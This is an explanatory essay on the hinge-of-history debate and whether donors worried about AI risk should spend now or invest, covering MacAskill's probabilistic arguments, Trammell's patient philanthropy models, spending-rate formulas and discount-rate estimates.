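# The hinge-of-history debate and when to spend money on AI risk

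## The question of giving now or later, and where the hinge of history comes in

The hinge of history is a hypothetical period in which people have far more influence over the long-run future than at other times. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea its name and believed that humanity is living through such a period now. The idea bears on when to give money away. A donor who worries about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can spend a million dollars this year, for instance on research into making AI systems safe, or put the money into shares and give a larger sum in ten, fifty or two hundred years. By then, better projects may exist, or it may be too late for any project to help.

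### What waiting buys

The simplest reason to wait is compound interest. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) assumes a return of 5% a year after inflation and finds that a sum invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. At that rate $1,000 becomes $17 million, a figure Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) use to introduce an interview with the economist Philip Trammell, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…*. Trammell notes that American shares have returned more than 7% a year on average over the past century, a rate at which money roughly doubles every decade. Over a hundred years it would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold, so a donor's reason for spending now instead of a century from now must outweigh that growth.

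These multiples overstate the benefit of saving, because the world grows richer in the meantime and doing good may become more expensive as it does. MacAskill gives a more cautious figure that allows for this. If the return on investment is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the invested money makes up about seven times as large a share of that economy after 200 years. That is far less than 17,000 times, and it still requires the gap between returns and growth to last two centuries while the money stays with people who share the original donor's aims. Over the periods that matter to someone worried about AI, the gains are smaller still. At 5%, a donor has 1.6 times the money after ten years and 2.7 times after twenty.

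The argument for investing money for centuries before spending it rests on longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most, or at least a great deal, in deciding what to do. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so a longtermist who waits three centuries gives up only a tiny fraction of the future the money could influence, and leaves a much larger sum to whoever spends it then. MacAskill concludes that longtermists start with a presumption in favour of investing. Exceptionally good opportunities today could overturn that presumption, if later donors would do less good even with their far larger sums. Longtermists therefore have reason to ask whether Parfit was right that we live at the hinge of history.

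### From Parfit's remark to a definition

Parfit made the claim at least three times over three decades. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history", and pointed to two centuries of unprecedented change and to the coming power to transform human beings. He thought that if people act wisely for a few more centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. He made the boldest version of the claim in a June 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, a debating society. (The Oxford Union (2015) posted the recording that October, so some references give the later date.) Parfit thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case only humans could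 found a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and the present may be critical for the whole universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it".

MacAskill points out that Parfit asserts all this in his books without arguing for it. The talk does contain one argument, which is that a large enough asteroid impact could end human history and settlements on other planets would guard against that, so the time before people spread out is the most dangerous. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Its reference entry *Hinge of history* lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky as supporters of the claim alongside Parfit. It also describes the view as arguably implicit in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the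 dangers of advanced AI.

Trammell tied the phrase to the timing of donations in *Philanthropy Timing and the Hinge of History* (2019), a talk in San Francisco that June. In the abstract, Trammell described the hinge as a time with high-impact opportunities that will soon vanish. Three months later, MacAskill published *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) on the EA Forum, then reworked the post into a chapter. The chapter circulated from 2020 and appeared in 2022 in an Oxford University Press volume on Parfit's legacy.

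MacAskill replaced the vague phrase "most important" with a measure that a donor can act on. He calls it influentialness, which is how much expected good a unit of resources does at a given time if someone spends it directly rather than investing it. (Expected good is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) In Trammell's model, three things determine how much good a donor does in a given year: the amount spent, how quickly the good done by each extra dollar declines, and a scale factor for the quality of that year's opportunities. Influentialness is the scale factor. MacAskill applies it to people at particular times, not to times alone, because a poor farmer in the Central African Republic may live at an important point in history and have no way to affect it. The measure has to exclude investment because otherwise an early donor could always match a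 later one by saving the money and passing it on.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises two difficulties with this definition. First, MacAskill tests the claim that present people are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live, which assumes that humanity survives, whereas Parfit's point was that survival is in doubt. Second, someone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would have no reason to lower the risk of extinction this century, because its truth guarantees that extinction does not happen. MacAskill says he is not interpreting Parfit, but the difference matters when he assigns the claim a probability.

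Mogensen also objects that the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, which raises the question of whether money spent on recruiting them counts too. If investment means any spending aimed at distant results, then nearly everything a longtermist does is investment, leaving almost nothing to compare it with. A grant to train young AI safety researchers is hard to classify because it pays for work now and also increases the number of researchers available later.

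The definition does make one distinction that Parfit's phrase doesn't, between pivotal and influential times. Much depends on what people do at a pivotal time, and at an influential time they also know enough to turn resources into good results. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire human future but could not have known it, at a time that was pivotal but not influential. He also gives a numerical example of the value of knowing more. Suppose that a good decision about some money is worth 1 unit and a bad one nothing, and that a donor today has a 60% chance of deciding well while a later donor would have an 80% chance. Passing the money on gains 0.2 units in expectation, so today's donor should do it if doing so loses less than that in other ways.

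Money can also have little influence at a pivotal time. In the interview with Wiblin and Lempel, Trammell says the Cuban missile crisis was pivotal, but it does not seem that money could have done much to change its course, which depended on presidents and other leaders. The same may prove true of the years in which a few companies and governments decide how to handle very powerful AI.

### Two pictures of a special present

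MacAskill knows of two worldviews that would make the present special, each involving a different threat to the future. One is the time of perils, a period of unusually high risk of human extinction, after which the risk falls. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and, with it, the power to destroy themselves. Some survive by setting limits on what they may do, and others perish. On this view, humanity entered its time of perils with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will add to the danger. The period ends within a few centuries, either because people become wise enough to handle their technology or because they have settled other planets.

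A high risk is not enough to make the present a hinge. If the risk will be higher in some later century, that century may matter more. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, so getting through this century is worth much less. And if nobody can reduce the risk, donors have nothing useful to fund.

Value lock-in is a point after which whoever holds power can keep their values in force indefinitely. The future could go wrong through extinction, but a surviving civilisation could also be stuck permanently with bad aims. The leading candidate for the cause of lock-in is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described it as "AI that is as good as humans". Such a system could do AI research and produce systems that are even better at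 it. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. In a scenario that MacAskill draws from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, one self-improving system might overtake the rest of humanity combined within days or weeks. Its goals, or the preferences of whoever controlled it, would then determine what happens to everything that humanity could ever reach.

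MacAskill's 2019 post also gives a broader version of the lock-in view, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. In this version, the decisive moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the values of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing, and the change need not be sudden.

For AI, how near a person thinks that moment is depends on their AI timelines, the probabilities they give to different dates for the arrival of AGI. Timelines have shortened a great deal. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a decade ago people who debated the dangers of AI disagreed over whether AGI was more than a century away or could come in as little as 20 years. Now even relative sceptics about the danger often expect it within five or ten years. A donor has ample time to save if lock-in will come at some point in the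 next few centuries, but not if it might come within five years.

### Whether now is the hinge, and whether to spend now

The claim that the present is the most influential time does not imply that donors should spend now, nor does the second claim imply the first. Suppose a donor has too little money to use up the good projects, and a dollar does 10 units of good this year but would do 7 in ten years. The present is then the more influential of the two dates. But if the dollar is invested at 5% a year, it grows to $1.63 by the later date and does 11.4 units of good, so the donor should wait.

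In a different version of the example, a dollar spent in ten years would do 11 units of good if the future is still open by then, but the donor sees an even chance that a catastrophe or a lock-in comes first. The present is no longer the more influential date, yet the donor should spend at once, because the saved dollar, grown to $1.63, would do only about 9 units of good in expectation (half of 1.63 times 11). The more influential date and the better date to spend can differ because MacAskill, following Trammell, leaves the chance of an early catastrophe or lock-in out of influentialness and counts it in the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a donor counts later good for less.

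Trammell considers a case in which the next 400 years are all about equally influential, and far more influential than any year afterwards. Parfit would be right that we live at the hinge of history, but Trammell would still advise investing, because a donor could spend vastly more in year 350, when influence would still be high. Heavy spending today is justified only if this year or this decade stands out from the ones just after it. But the present need not be the most important time ever. Trammell thinks it may be enough for this century to matter most among the next ten, since over longer spans thieves, or heirs with other aims, are likely to get hold of the savings.

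Even a clear trend in influentialness would not settle whether a donor should give now or later. Mogensen supposes that the good done by direct spending has risen throughout history, and that the good done by investing has risen by the same amount. A donor who looked only at the first trend would infer that it is better to wait, even though the two options have always been equally good. The donor needs to compare spending now with keeping the money to spend at a particular later date.

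In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill now works, says that a donor to AI safety making this comparison should consider both the probability of each possible date of AGI and the good that a given strategy would do if AGI came then. Forethought calls the second quantity leverage and estimates only how it differs between early and late dates, not how likely those dates are. An early date can be quite likely and still deserve less money than its probability suggests, if donors could change little in the time left.

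These disagreements have produced five positions. MacAskill's chapter is the main statement of the view that the present is probably not the most influential time. Trammell and other advocates of patient philanthropy hold that donors should invest for decades or longer. Others believe that AI makes the coming years decisive, and MacAskill has since moved towards this view. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson expect AGI soon but argue that large donors should keep most of their money until AI can do most of the work. In reply, Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026) argues for giving much more before new AI fortunes arrive.

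## The view that the present is probably not the most influential time

MacAskill's case against the hinge of history starts from the number of people still to come. He tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, meaning something like the top million. He thinks Parfit would probably have given this claim a probability above 10%. MacAskill argues that it deserves a far lower one, because it is extremely improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, and because influence has been growing for centuries and should keep growing.

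### The odds before any evidence

A prior probability is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. MacAskill bases his prior here on the self-sampling assumption. In the philosopher Teru Thomas's wording, which MacAskill uses, a rational agent's priors place the agent "uniformly at random within each possible world". This means that before you know anything particular about yourself, you should think yourself equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. If n people ever live and m of them have some distinction, your prior probability of having it is m divided by n. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million inhabitants, so each of them should start with a probability of about 1 in 54,000 of being one of its hundred funniest people, before considering evidence such as whether people laugh at their jokes.

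The same rule gives tiny probabilities when n is the number of people in a long future. The Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. If humanity also settles a thousandth of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each, the total is a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. MacAskill's argument also works with a much smaller future. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the probability is 1 in 100 million, the figure he uses for the rest of the argument.

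These odds assume a long future. If humanity dies out soon, people alive now could easily be among the most influential ever. MacAskill accepts this in the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), and says he isn't fully comfortable with how extinction fits into his priors. He sets early extinction aside because longtermists care most about the worlds in which their efforts succeed and a vast future follows. Someone who thinks this generation can secure such a future has to believe that, if it does, its members will have been the most influential of trillions upon trillions of people.

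### Why the claim is fishy as well as improbable

People rightly believe extremely improbable things all the time. Any exact sequence dealt from a well-shuffled pack of cards had a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who sees it on the table should believe it. MacAskill says the hinge claim is more like seeing the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs and on through the other suits. That sequence is as probable as any other if someone shuffled the pack, but it is "fishy" because another explanation, that nobody shuffled, would make it likely. Even someone who had thought there was only one chance in a million that the dealer forgot to shuffle should now be almost certain of it, because a shuffled pack comes out in order once in 10^68 deals and an unshuffled one nearly always does.

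The belief that we live at the most influential time in history may instead come from a mistake in reasoning. People who reason badly about history can easily come to believe this, whereas people who reason well would very rarely have grounds to, so anyone who reaches this conclusion should suspect their reasoning. MacAskill remarks in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that concluding we live in the 1,047th most influential century would raise no such suspicion. The post also considers a stranger explanation, that we live in a computer simulation, since our descendants might simulate the most influential period more often than others. MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on this and left it out of the chapter.

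How suspicious we should be depends on how well people judge whether their own time is unusually influential, and MacAskill names two biases that could mislead them. The first is salience, since we see current events far more vividly than we can imagine the technologies and institutions of later centuries. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to crush the rival lords at once, because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did go on to unify China, but few people now would rank the moment so high. The second is confirmation bias. MacAskill and Parfit both wanted the world to do much more to prevent extinction, and people who want that have a motive to overstate the danger.

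The 2019 post also cites people's poor track record of judging new technologies, with examples they wrongly feared, such as trains, bicycles and many modern drugs. This is weaker support. MacAskill calls the examples anecdotes and asks for a proper study of whether people tend to overreact or underreact. The examples also show people misjudging a technology's danger rather than its importance, since trains did transform the world.

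### How much evidence it would take

The Bayes factor measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The statistician Valen Johnson (2013) describes it in the same way, as the relative probability of the observed data under the competing hypotheses. The rule for using it is short:

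odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before the evidence

A footnote in MacAskill's chapter mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, the ratio of the probability of the claim to that of its negation, given the evidence. The error does not affect the argument, because the calculation in the main text uses the standard Bayes factor.

Moving from a prior of 1 in 100 million to a probability of 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million, because the odds have to rise from about 1:100 million to 1:9. A randomised controlled trial that just reaches statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.05, has a Bayes factor of around 3, and Johnson reports that many statisticians put it at 3 or 4. Statisticians conventionally call a Bayes factor of 100 "decisive". MacAskill concludes that the case for a hinge would need about three million times the evidential weight of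 a well-run trial.

That multiple overstates the gap, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would together exceed 10 million. But the evidence for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in is not like fifteen independent trials. MacAskill describes it as a set of informal arguments about future events, which rest neither on data nor on well-understood mechanisms, and which few outside critics had examined in depth. He does not assess those arguments individually, but says that even if they seemed compelling, he finds it hard to see how they could be strong enough.

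MacAskill reaches a similar result with a different argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Even if people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, people at other times might see equally convincing signs. If this happened in just one of the past hundred centuries, the Bayes factor is at most 100. MacAskill thinks it happened more often, given the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. The post uses a prior of 1 in 100,000 for the present century, so a factor of 100 raises the probability to 1 in 1,000. At that probability, about a thousand people would have wrongly concluded that they lived at the hinge for every person who concluded it correctly.

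A weaker claim is that the present is enormously influential but not the most influential time of all. MacAskill replies that being in one of the top ten periods is only ten times as probable as being in the top one. If a still more influential time lies ahead, altruists should try to send money to it. And on the view he draws from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the arrival of superintelligent AI is the decisive moment for everything that follows, so anyone who cannot accept the stronger claim must also reject that view.

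Greg Lewis made a more damaging reply in the comments on the 2019 post. Like Trammell, Lewis held that donors need to compare the present only with times their money can reach, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill largely accepts this. If a hundred billion people live over the next thousand years, the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is 1 in 100,000, and the Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 falls from 10 million to about 10,000. Most of the original improbability is therefore irrelevant to when to give. MacAskill still thinks the restricted claim is unlikely, because the features that might make the coming millennium special do not distinguish people alive today from people alive in 2300. Ord, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and Mogensen have raised further objections to the argument.

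### Influence has grown with knowledge

Besides arguing that the evidence for a hinge is too weak, MacAskill offers evidence against one, which should count whatever prior a person starts from. Comparable people have become more influential over time, mostly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so the people we can pass our money to will probably be more influential than we are.

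MacAskill begins with a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to help the distant future. This person believes that witches can summon storms, that mice arise spontaneously from piles of straw and that a corpse bleeds when its murderer comes near. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could end humanity, but nobody knows about the threat or could do anything about it. The person's moral views are even worse by present standards, and include the beliefs that slavery is part of the natural order and that women and people of other religions count for less. MacAskill thinks that such a person should clearly have passed their money on to us, though he allows that a donor in 1600 may have had a rare chance to shape values through religious institutions that lasted for centuries.

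The comparison is closer for 1920 and 1970, because some people could by then have known that new technology might threaten human survival. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. A donor in 1970 could have done little about engineered pathogens or misaligned AI. MacAskill finds the same pattern for donors who only want to help people of their own time. In the 1920s, donors could not buy cheap life-saving medicines for the world's poorest people, because the medicines did not exist. By the 1970s they did, and smallpox eradication turned out to be extraordinarily good value, but donors could not reliably have picked it out in advance.

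In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill concedes that he had underestimated the donors of the 1950s, who could have learned of the risks from AI and biology by searching widely. He also names the rise of fascism and Stalinism as the biggest exception to his view, because an ideology that survives until lock-in lasts forever. But he would still have wanted a 1950s donor to save the money for later. On Ord's figures, AI is about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, so money not spent on nuclear security then could do more good against AI today. This defence makes the 1950s a good time to save because the present is so dangerous. Awkwardly for MacAskill, the same reasoning implies that today's donors should wait only if they expect a greater danger later or a much better understanding of how to deal with this one.

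MacAskill expects our understanding to improve greatly. In the chapter he lists things nobody yet knows, such as how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, and how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. Learning any of these could change what a careful donor funds. He also uses Parfit's own hopes for ethics to argue against the hinge claim. Parfit wrote that non-religious ethics "is at a very early stage" and might still make great progress. If so, later generations will discover moral errors in what we do now, and some of our best-intended projects may be doing harm.

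The moral half of this argument depends on an assumption about ethics, which MacAskill spells out in the 2019 post. Someone who thinks values are just a matter of personal attitude has no reason to pass money on to people whose values differ. A Victorian who thought this would have preferred a foundation devoted to Victorian values, however well informed later generations became. MacAskill leans towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If that view is correct, later people may be right about things we have wrong.

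The half of the argument about opportunities is less secure. In a 2019 paper, *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill weighs two trends. People keep inventing new ways to help, but a richer world also funds the best existing ones first. According to Riley Harris, who summarised the paper, MacAskill tentatively thought that opportunities were getting worse over time, while donors were getting better at recognising the good ones. The paper deals largely with charity in general, whereas the chapter is about the long-run future, so the two need not conflict. Still, they suggest that the argument has to rest mainly on growing knowledge.

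MacAskill does not think the argument implies that every generation should save and none should spend. He expects the growth of knowledge to slow eventually, and each generation of delay leaves less of the future to influence, so at some point waiting loses more than it gains. He tells Wiblin and Harris that better knowledge favours acting late and the chance of lock-in favours acting early, and he looks to history to see which has mattered more. But no lock-in has happened yet. Knowledge mattered more during centuries when the chance of lock-in was low, and that is little guide to what happens once a lock-in is close.

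### What is unusual about the present

MacAskill grants that two facts about our time support the hinge claim. The first is Parfit's point from the Oxford talk, that everyone lives on one planet and a single disaster could kill them all. The world economy is also tiny compared with that of an interstellar civilisation, so a given sum of money is an unusually large share of it. And a person can now reach almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other solar system would take four years.

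MacAskill says these considerations call for a major upward revision of the prior. He tells Wiblin and Harris that it makes little difference whether the prior is one in a million or one in a trillion, because living so early justifies a correspondingly large revision. The dispute is then mostly about how much each unusual feature of the present should raise the probability. MacAskill thinks these features don't raise it enough to make the present probably the most influential time.

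MacAskill doubts that settling other planets would make humanity much safer. The annual risk of a major asteroid collision is about one in a hundred million, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide. Many mammal species survived the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and humans are far more numerous and better equipped than those mammals were. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six and attributes almost two-thirds of it to misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence that could kill everyone on one planet could do the same on two with little more difficulty. People may also be able to influence all of civilisation easily for a very long time. Humanity might stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and after that in the solar system, where a signal at light speed takes only about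 an hour to cross the asteroid belt from side to side.

MacAskill considers rapid growth the stronger of the two considerations. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, and this cannot last. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy, a calculation that goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. So the present belongs to a short and exceptional period. If particular inventions will decide humanity's fate, people are more likely to find them while technology is advancing quickly. Someone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should therefore think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within this span of roughly 10,000 years.

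But that 10%, spread evenly over 10,000 years, comes to 0.1% for the present century. MacAskill's own estimate in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". He had the impression that many longtermists he knew would have said more than 30%.

He adds that fast change can make longtermists less effective. Most people care mainly about the near future, so in a stable world projects that pay off only after centuries would be neglected and cheap, but in a changing world they may come to nothing. In the interview, he gives the example of the competing video formats VHS and Betamax. A win for the better format would have mattered for only a few years before DVDs replaced both, but for much longer if technology had stood still.

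In *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, a 2020 conference session, MacAskill called fast economic growth the strongest argument for a hinge and said he had become more open to growth of 5%, 10% or more a year during this century. He told Wiblin and Harris there was something like a 10% chance of a shift to much faster growth this century. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had said the chance was certainly higher. Much of MacAskill's scepticism about the hinge therefore depended on a forecast about technology, which can't be derived from the arithmetic of future populations.

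### What follows for donors

MacAskill concludes in the chapter that impartial altruists should generally invest their resources instead of trying to do good immediately. He suggests in the 2019 post that, besides saving and recruiting, research in social science and moral philosophy looks unusually promising because it adds to the knowledge that later donors will depend on.

MacAskill still allows in his post that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge might justify spending significant sums on whatever would be best if we do, because so much would be at stake. The disagreement is over how much to spend now and how much to save. He told Wiblin and Harris that the best plan under a quantitative model would very likely be to spend some money and save some every year. The split would depend on how fast returns diminish, how many longtermists there will be later, what investments earn and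 how much donors will learn by waiting. He added that the movement might turn out to have been "doing the right thing by accident", because Open Philanthropy, then its largest funder, was already spending less than the expected return on its assets.

Lewis also objected that such a sceptical donor might never spend at all. If strong signs of a hinge raise the probability only to 1%, then 1% may be as confident as anyone ever becomes, and a donor who waits for certainty will still be waiting when the catastrophe arrives. MacAskill agreed that donors don't need high confidence to act, and said they should compare their present probability with how high they expect it to go in the next 20 or 50 years. He disagreed only with spending everything now, since a donor who is 1% confident today could well be 1% confident again in 50 years.

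In the *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, MacAskill regretted not stressing that donors are choosing between giving this year and giving in a decade or a century. A donor with little money should expect to wait most of the time and then "pounce" when an exceptional chance appears.

MacAskill's advice in 2020 also rested on his view that AGI was quite unlikely within a decade or so. He was glad that some people were preparing for that possibility, but thought it would be very bad for the whole effective altruism movement to stake everything on it. He wanted the movement to think in centuries, because most social movements had most of their impact more than a hundred years after their first ideas appeared. On that scale, he said, getting the movement's ideas exactly right mattered more than growing quickly. By his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had changed his mind about both AI timelines and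 whether the present is the hinge of history.

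## The view that donors should invest for decades or longer

MacAskill's case for saving depends mostly on what people will learn. Trammell, who worked on the question at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, makes a case that doesn't depend on anyone learning anything. He starts by observing that most people are impatient and that interest rates reflect this.

Most people would rather have a benefit now than the same benefit in 20 years, and they care less about their descendants than about themselves. Economists call this pure time preference. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell supposes that an investment reliably pays 6% a year. People who spend their last dollar now instead of investing it must then value it about as much as $1.06 next year. If people will also be richer next year, so that making them better off by the same amount will cost 4% more, that accounts for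 four of the six percentage points, and impatience accounts for the other two. A donor who cares equally about wellbeing whenever it occurs can therefore do about 2% more good by investing for a year before giving, and the gain compounds.

Trammell had already made this argument in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018), where "RPTP" stands for "rate of pure time preference". He still thought then that the prospect of learning more should "swamp all else". The argument from impatience doesn't depend on economic growth. If growth stopped, returns would fall, but they would still exceed the rise in the cost of helping people as long as people stayed impatient.

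Land leases show how cheaply a patient buyer can acquire land for the distant future. According to Trammell, a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land. Someone who buys the land and sells such a lease on it therefore pays only about 10% of the price for ownership from year 100 onwards. If the same discount held for another hundred years, ownership from year 200 onwards would cost about 1%.

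Trammell takes the argument to an extreme case in which global poverty has disappeared and a fund can help only ordinary investors in rich countries. If their incomes grow at 2% a year, they will be about 250 times richer in 279 years, but a fund earning 4.4% a year will be 165,000 times larger. By his calculation, giving the fund to them would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest today, assuming that money still adds a little to the welfare of people that rich. He treats this as a minimum and doesn't recommend it, since a real fund would presumably find a better use for the money.

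### Why other people's impatience matters

A patient donor is rarely the only funder of a cause. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models several funders who pay for the same public good but discount the future at different rates. The impatient funders spend quickly, so from the patient donor's point of view the early years get too much money and the later years too little. The patient donor would worsen this imbalance by spending now. In the simplest versions of the model, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient funders spend nothing later. Trammell says the impatient funders also have a "first-mover advantage", because they can spend quickly and leave the patient ones to pay for the later years.

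Patience is most valuable for a small donor surrounded by impatient ones. As the patient donor's share of total funding shrinks towards zero, the good done by saving, relative to spending on a less patient schedule, typically grows without limit. This is because of diminishing returns, meaning that each dollar does less good as more is spent at one time. If impatient funders leave almost nothing for the distant future, the first dollars spent then do a great deal of good.

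The case for investing depends on good causes still being short of money later. Trammell accepts that causes such as the welfare of future people could become popular, leaving a patient fund with little to add. But he argues that even if there were a two-thirds chance of this, and the fund would then be worth nothing, its expected value would fall only to a third of what it would otherwise be, a small loss compared with the gains from centuries of compounding.

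In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) also considers a patient donor who can subsidise future spending by impatient partners. He finds that this donor often does best to invest everything until the fund is large enough to pay for subsidies that produce the spending schedule the donor wants. He concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

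In a reply to a reader of *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current…*, Trammell considers a narrow cause with one other funder, who starts with the same amount of money and has ordinary human impatience. He says a perfectly patient donor should begin spending after about fifty years. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, he suggests waiting perhaps a thousand years. He admits that such a fund would probably never last that long, but he thinks the policy would still do the most good in expectation. He adds that the whole case for waiting fails if it is morally right to care less about later people.

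COVID-19 gave an early example of the advice in practice. The interview took place before the pandemic, and Wiblin later asked Trammell whether patient donors should now spend. Trammell thought not, because most of the damage would occur within a few years, and governments and impatient philanthropists were willing to pay to prevent it. He thought patient donors should wait for crises whose effects last unusually long.

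### How much to spend each year

A patient donor who is the only funder of a cause, or who can coordinate with all the others, should normally spend something every year. The calculation uses a model of saving that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. If a donor spends x dollars in year t, then

good done in year t = a(t) × x^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here a(t) is the scale factor for that year's opportunities, which MacAskill calls influentialness, and η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. If η is 1, doubling the year's spending halves the value of the next dollar, and if η is 2, doubling it cuts that value by three-quarters. When η is 1, the formula becomes a(t) × log x, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The donor's money earns a return r, and δ (delta) is the discount rate, which covers the chance that money kept for later will be lost or useless.

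Imagine that the donor divides the capital today into one pot for each future year. If a dollar would do more good in one pot than in another, the donor should move it, so in the best plan a dollar does equal good in all of them. A dollar in the pot for year t grows by a factor of e^(rt), each resulting dollar does a(t) × x^(−η) of good, and the donor discounts this by e^(−δt). The product of these three must therefore be the same for every year. If the scale factor is constant, this happens only when spending grows at a rate of (r − δ)/η a year. The capital has to grow at that rate too, or the donor would eventually run out of money or leave some unspent for ever. Capital grows at r minus the share spent, so

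share to spend each year = r − (r − δ)/η = (δ + (η − 1)r)/η

In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), the independent researcher Michael Dickens writes this formula in the equivalent form (rη − r + δ)/η, which he credits to Trammell.

With a return of 5%, a discount rate of 1% and η equal to 1, the donor should spend 1% of the capital each year. A fund of $100 million would pay out $1 million in the first year. Its capital would grow at about 4% a year, so after a century it would be more than fifty times as large and pay out more than $50 million a year. When η is 1, the share doesn't depend on the return. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also makes the later fund larger, so each dollar spent then does less good, and the two effects cancel.

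The answer depends heavily on η, which nobody has measured for most causes. If η is 2, the same donor should spend 3% a year. If η is 0.5, the formula gives minus 3%, which means waiting another year is always better and the donor never spends.

The model represents a hinge of history through the scale factor. If η is 1 and opportunities in the coming decade are ten times as good as they will ever be again, the donor who should otherwise spend 1% a year should set aside about half of today's capital for that decade, instead of about a tenth.

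Trammell applied the rule to the effective altruism movement in 2020. He counted the roughly $10 billion that Open Philanthropy had to give, a few billion held by other rich donors and the present value of smaller donors' pledges. By his rough estimate, the movement was spending about 5% of this total each year. That would be the right amount if the discount rate were 5%, a rate that seemed quite high to him.

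### Estimates of the discount rate

Dickens tried to work out δ by estimating each of the risks it covers:

| Reason to discount | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| Superintelligent AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% |
| Value drift in an institution | 0.5% |
| Value drift in an individual | 10% |
| Changes in opportunities | −10% to +10% |

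Leaving out changes in opportunities, he puts the total for an institution at 0.5% to 2.3%. The upper figure seems to use a lower estimate for AI than the 3% in his table, since 3% would take the total above 3.5%. The AI figures are also old. They come from expert surveys and from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the 2020 forecast was a 50% chance of AGI by 2043. A 50% chance that AI will make a donor's money useless within ten years, by killing everyone or meeting all their needs, would alone add almost seven percentage points.

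Changes in opportunities could outweigh everything else in the table. The charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life, or doing equivalent good, through its best charity fell from about $3,460 in 2013 to about $440 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Dickens warns against taking these numbers literally. He expects donors to learn even faster in neglected fields such as existential risk, which could make the discount rate negative and favour postponing most spending. But he says good opportunities in some fields could be disappearing at 10% a year. These estimates therefore don't establish whether the discount rate for a donor to AI safety is positive or negative.

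Today's risks may also not last. A 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, if it never fell, would give humanity a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving another 10,000 years. Dickens thinks it more plausible that the risk is much lower or will fall, and he guesses that the long-run discount rate is 0.5%, mostly from value drift. He could not determine how much a fall in the discount rate should affect spending now. In one model, the donor should at first spend only slightly more than the long-run rate, and in another, the donor should spend at the current, higher rate.

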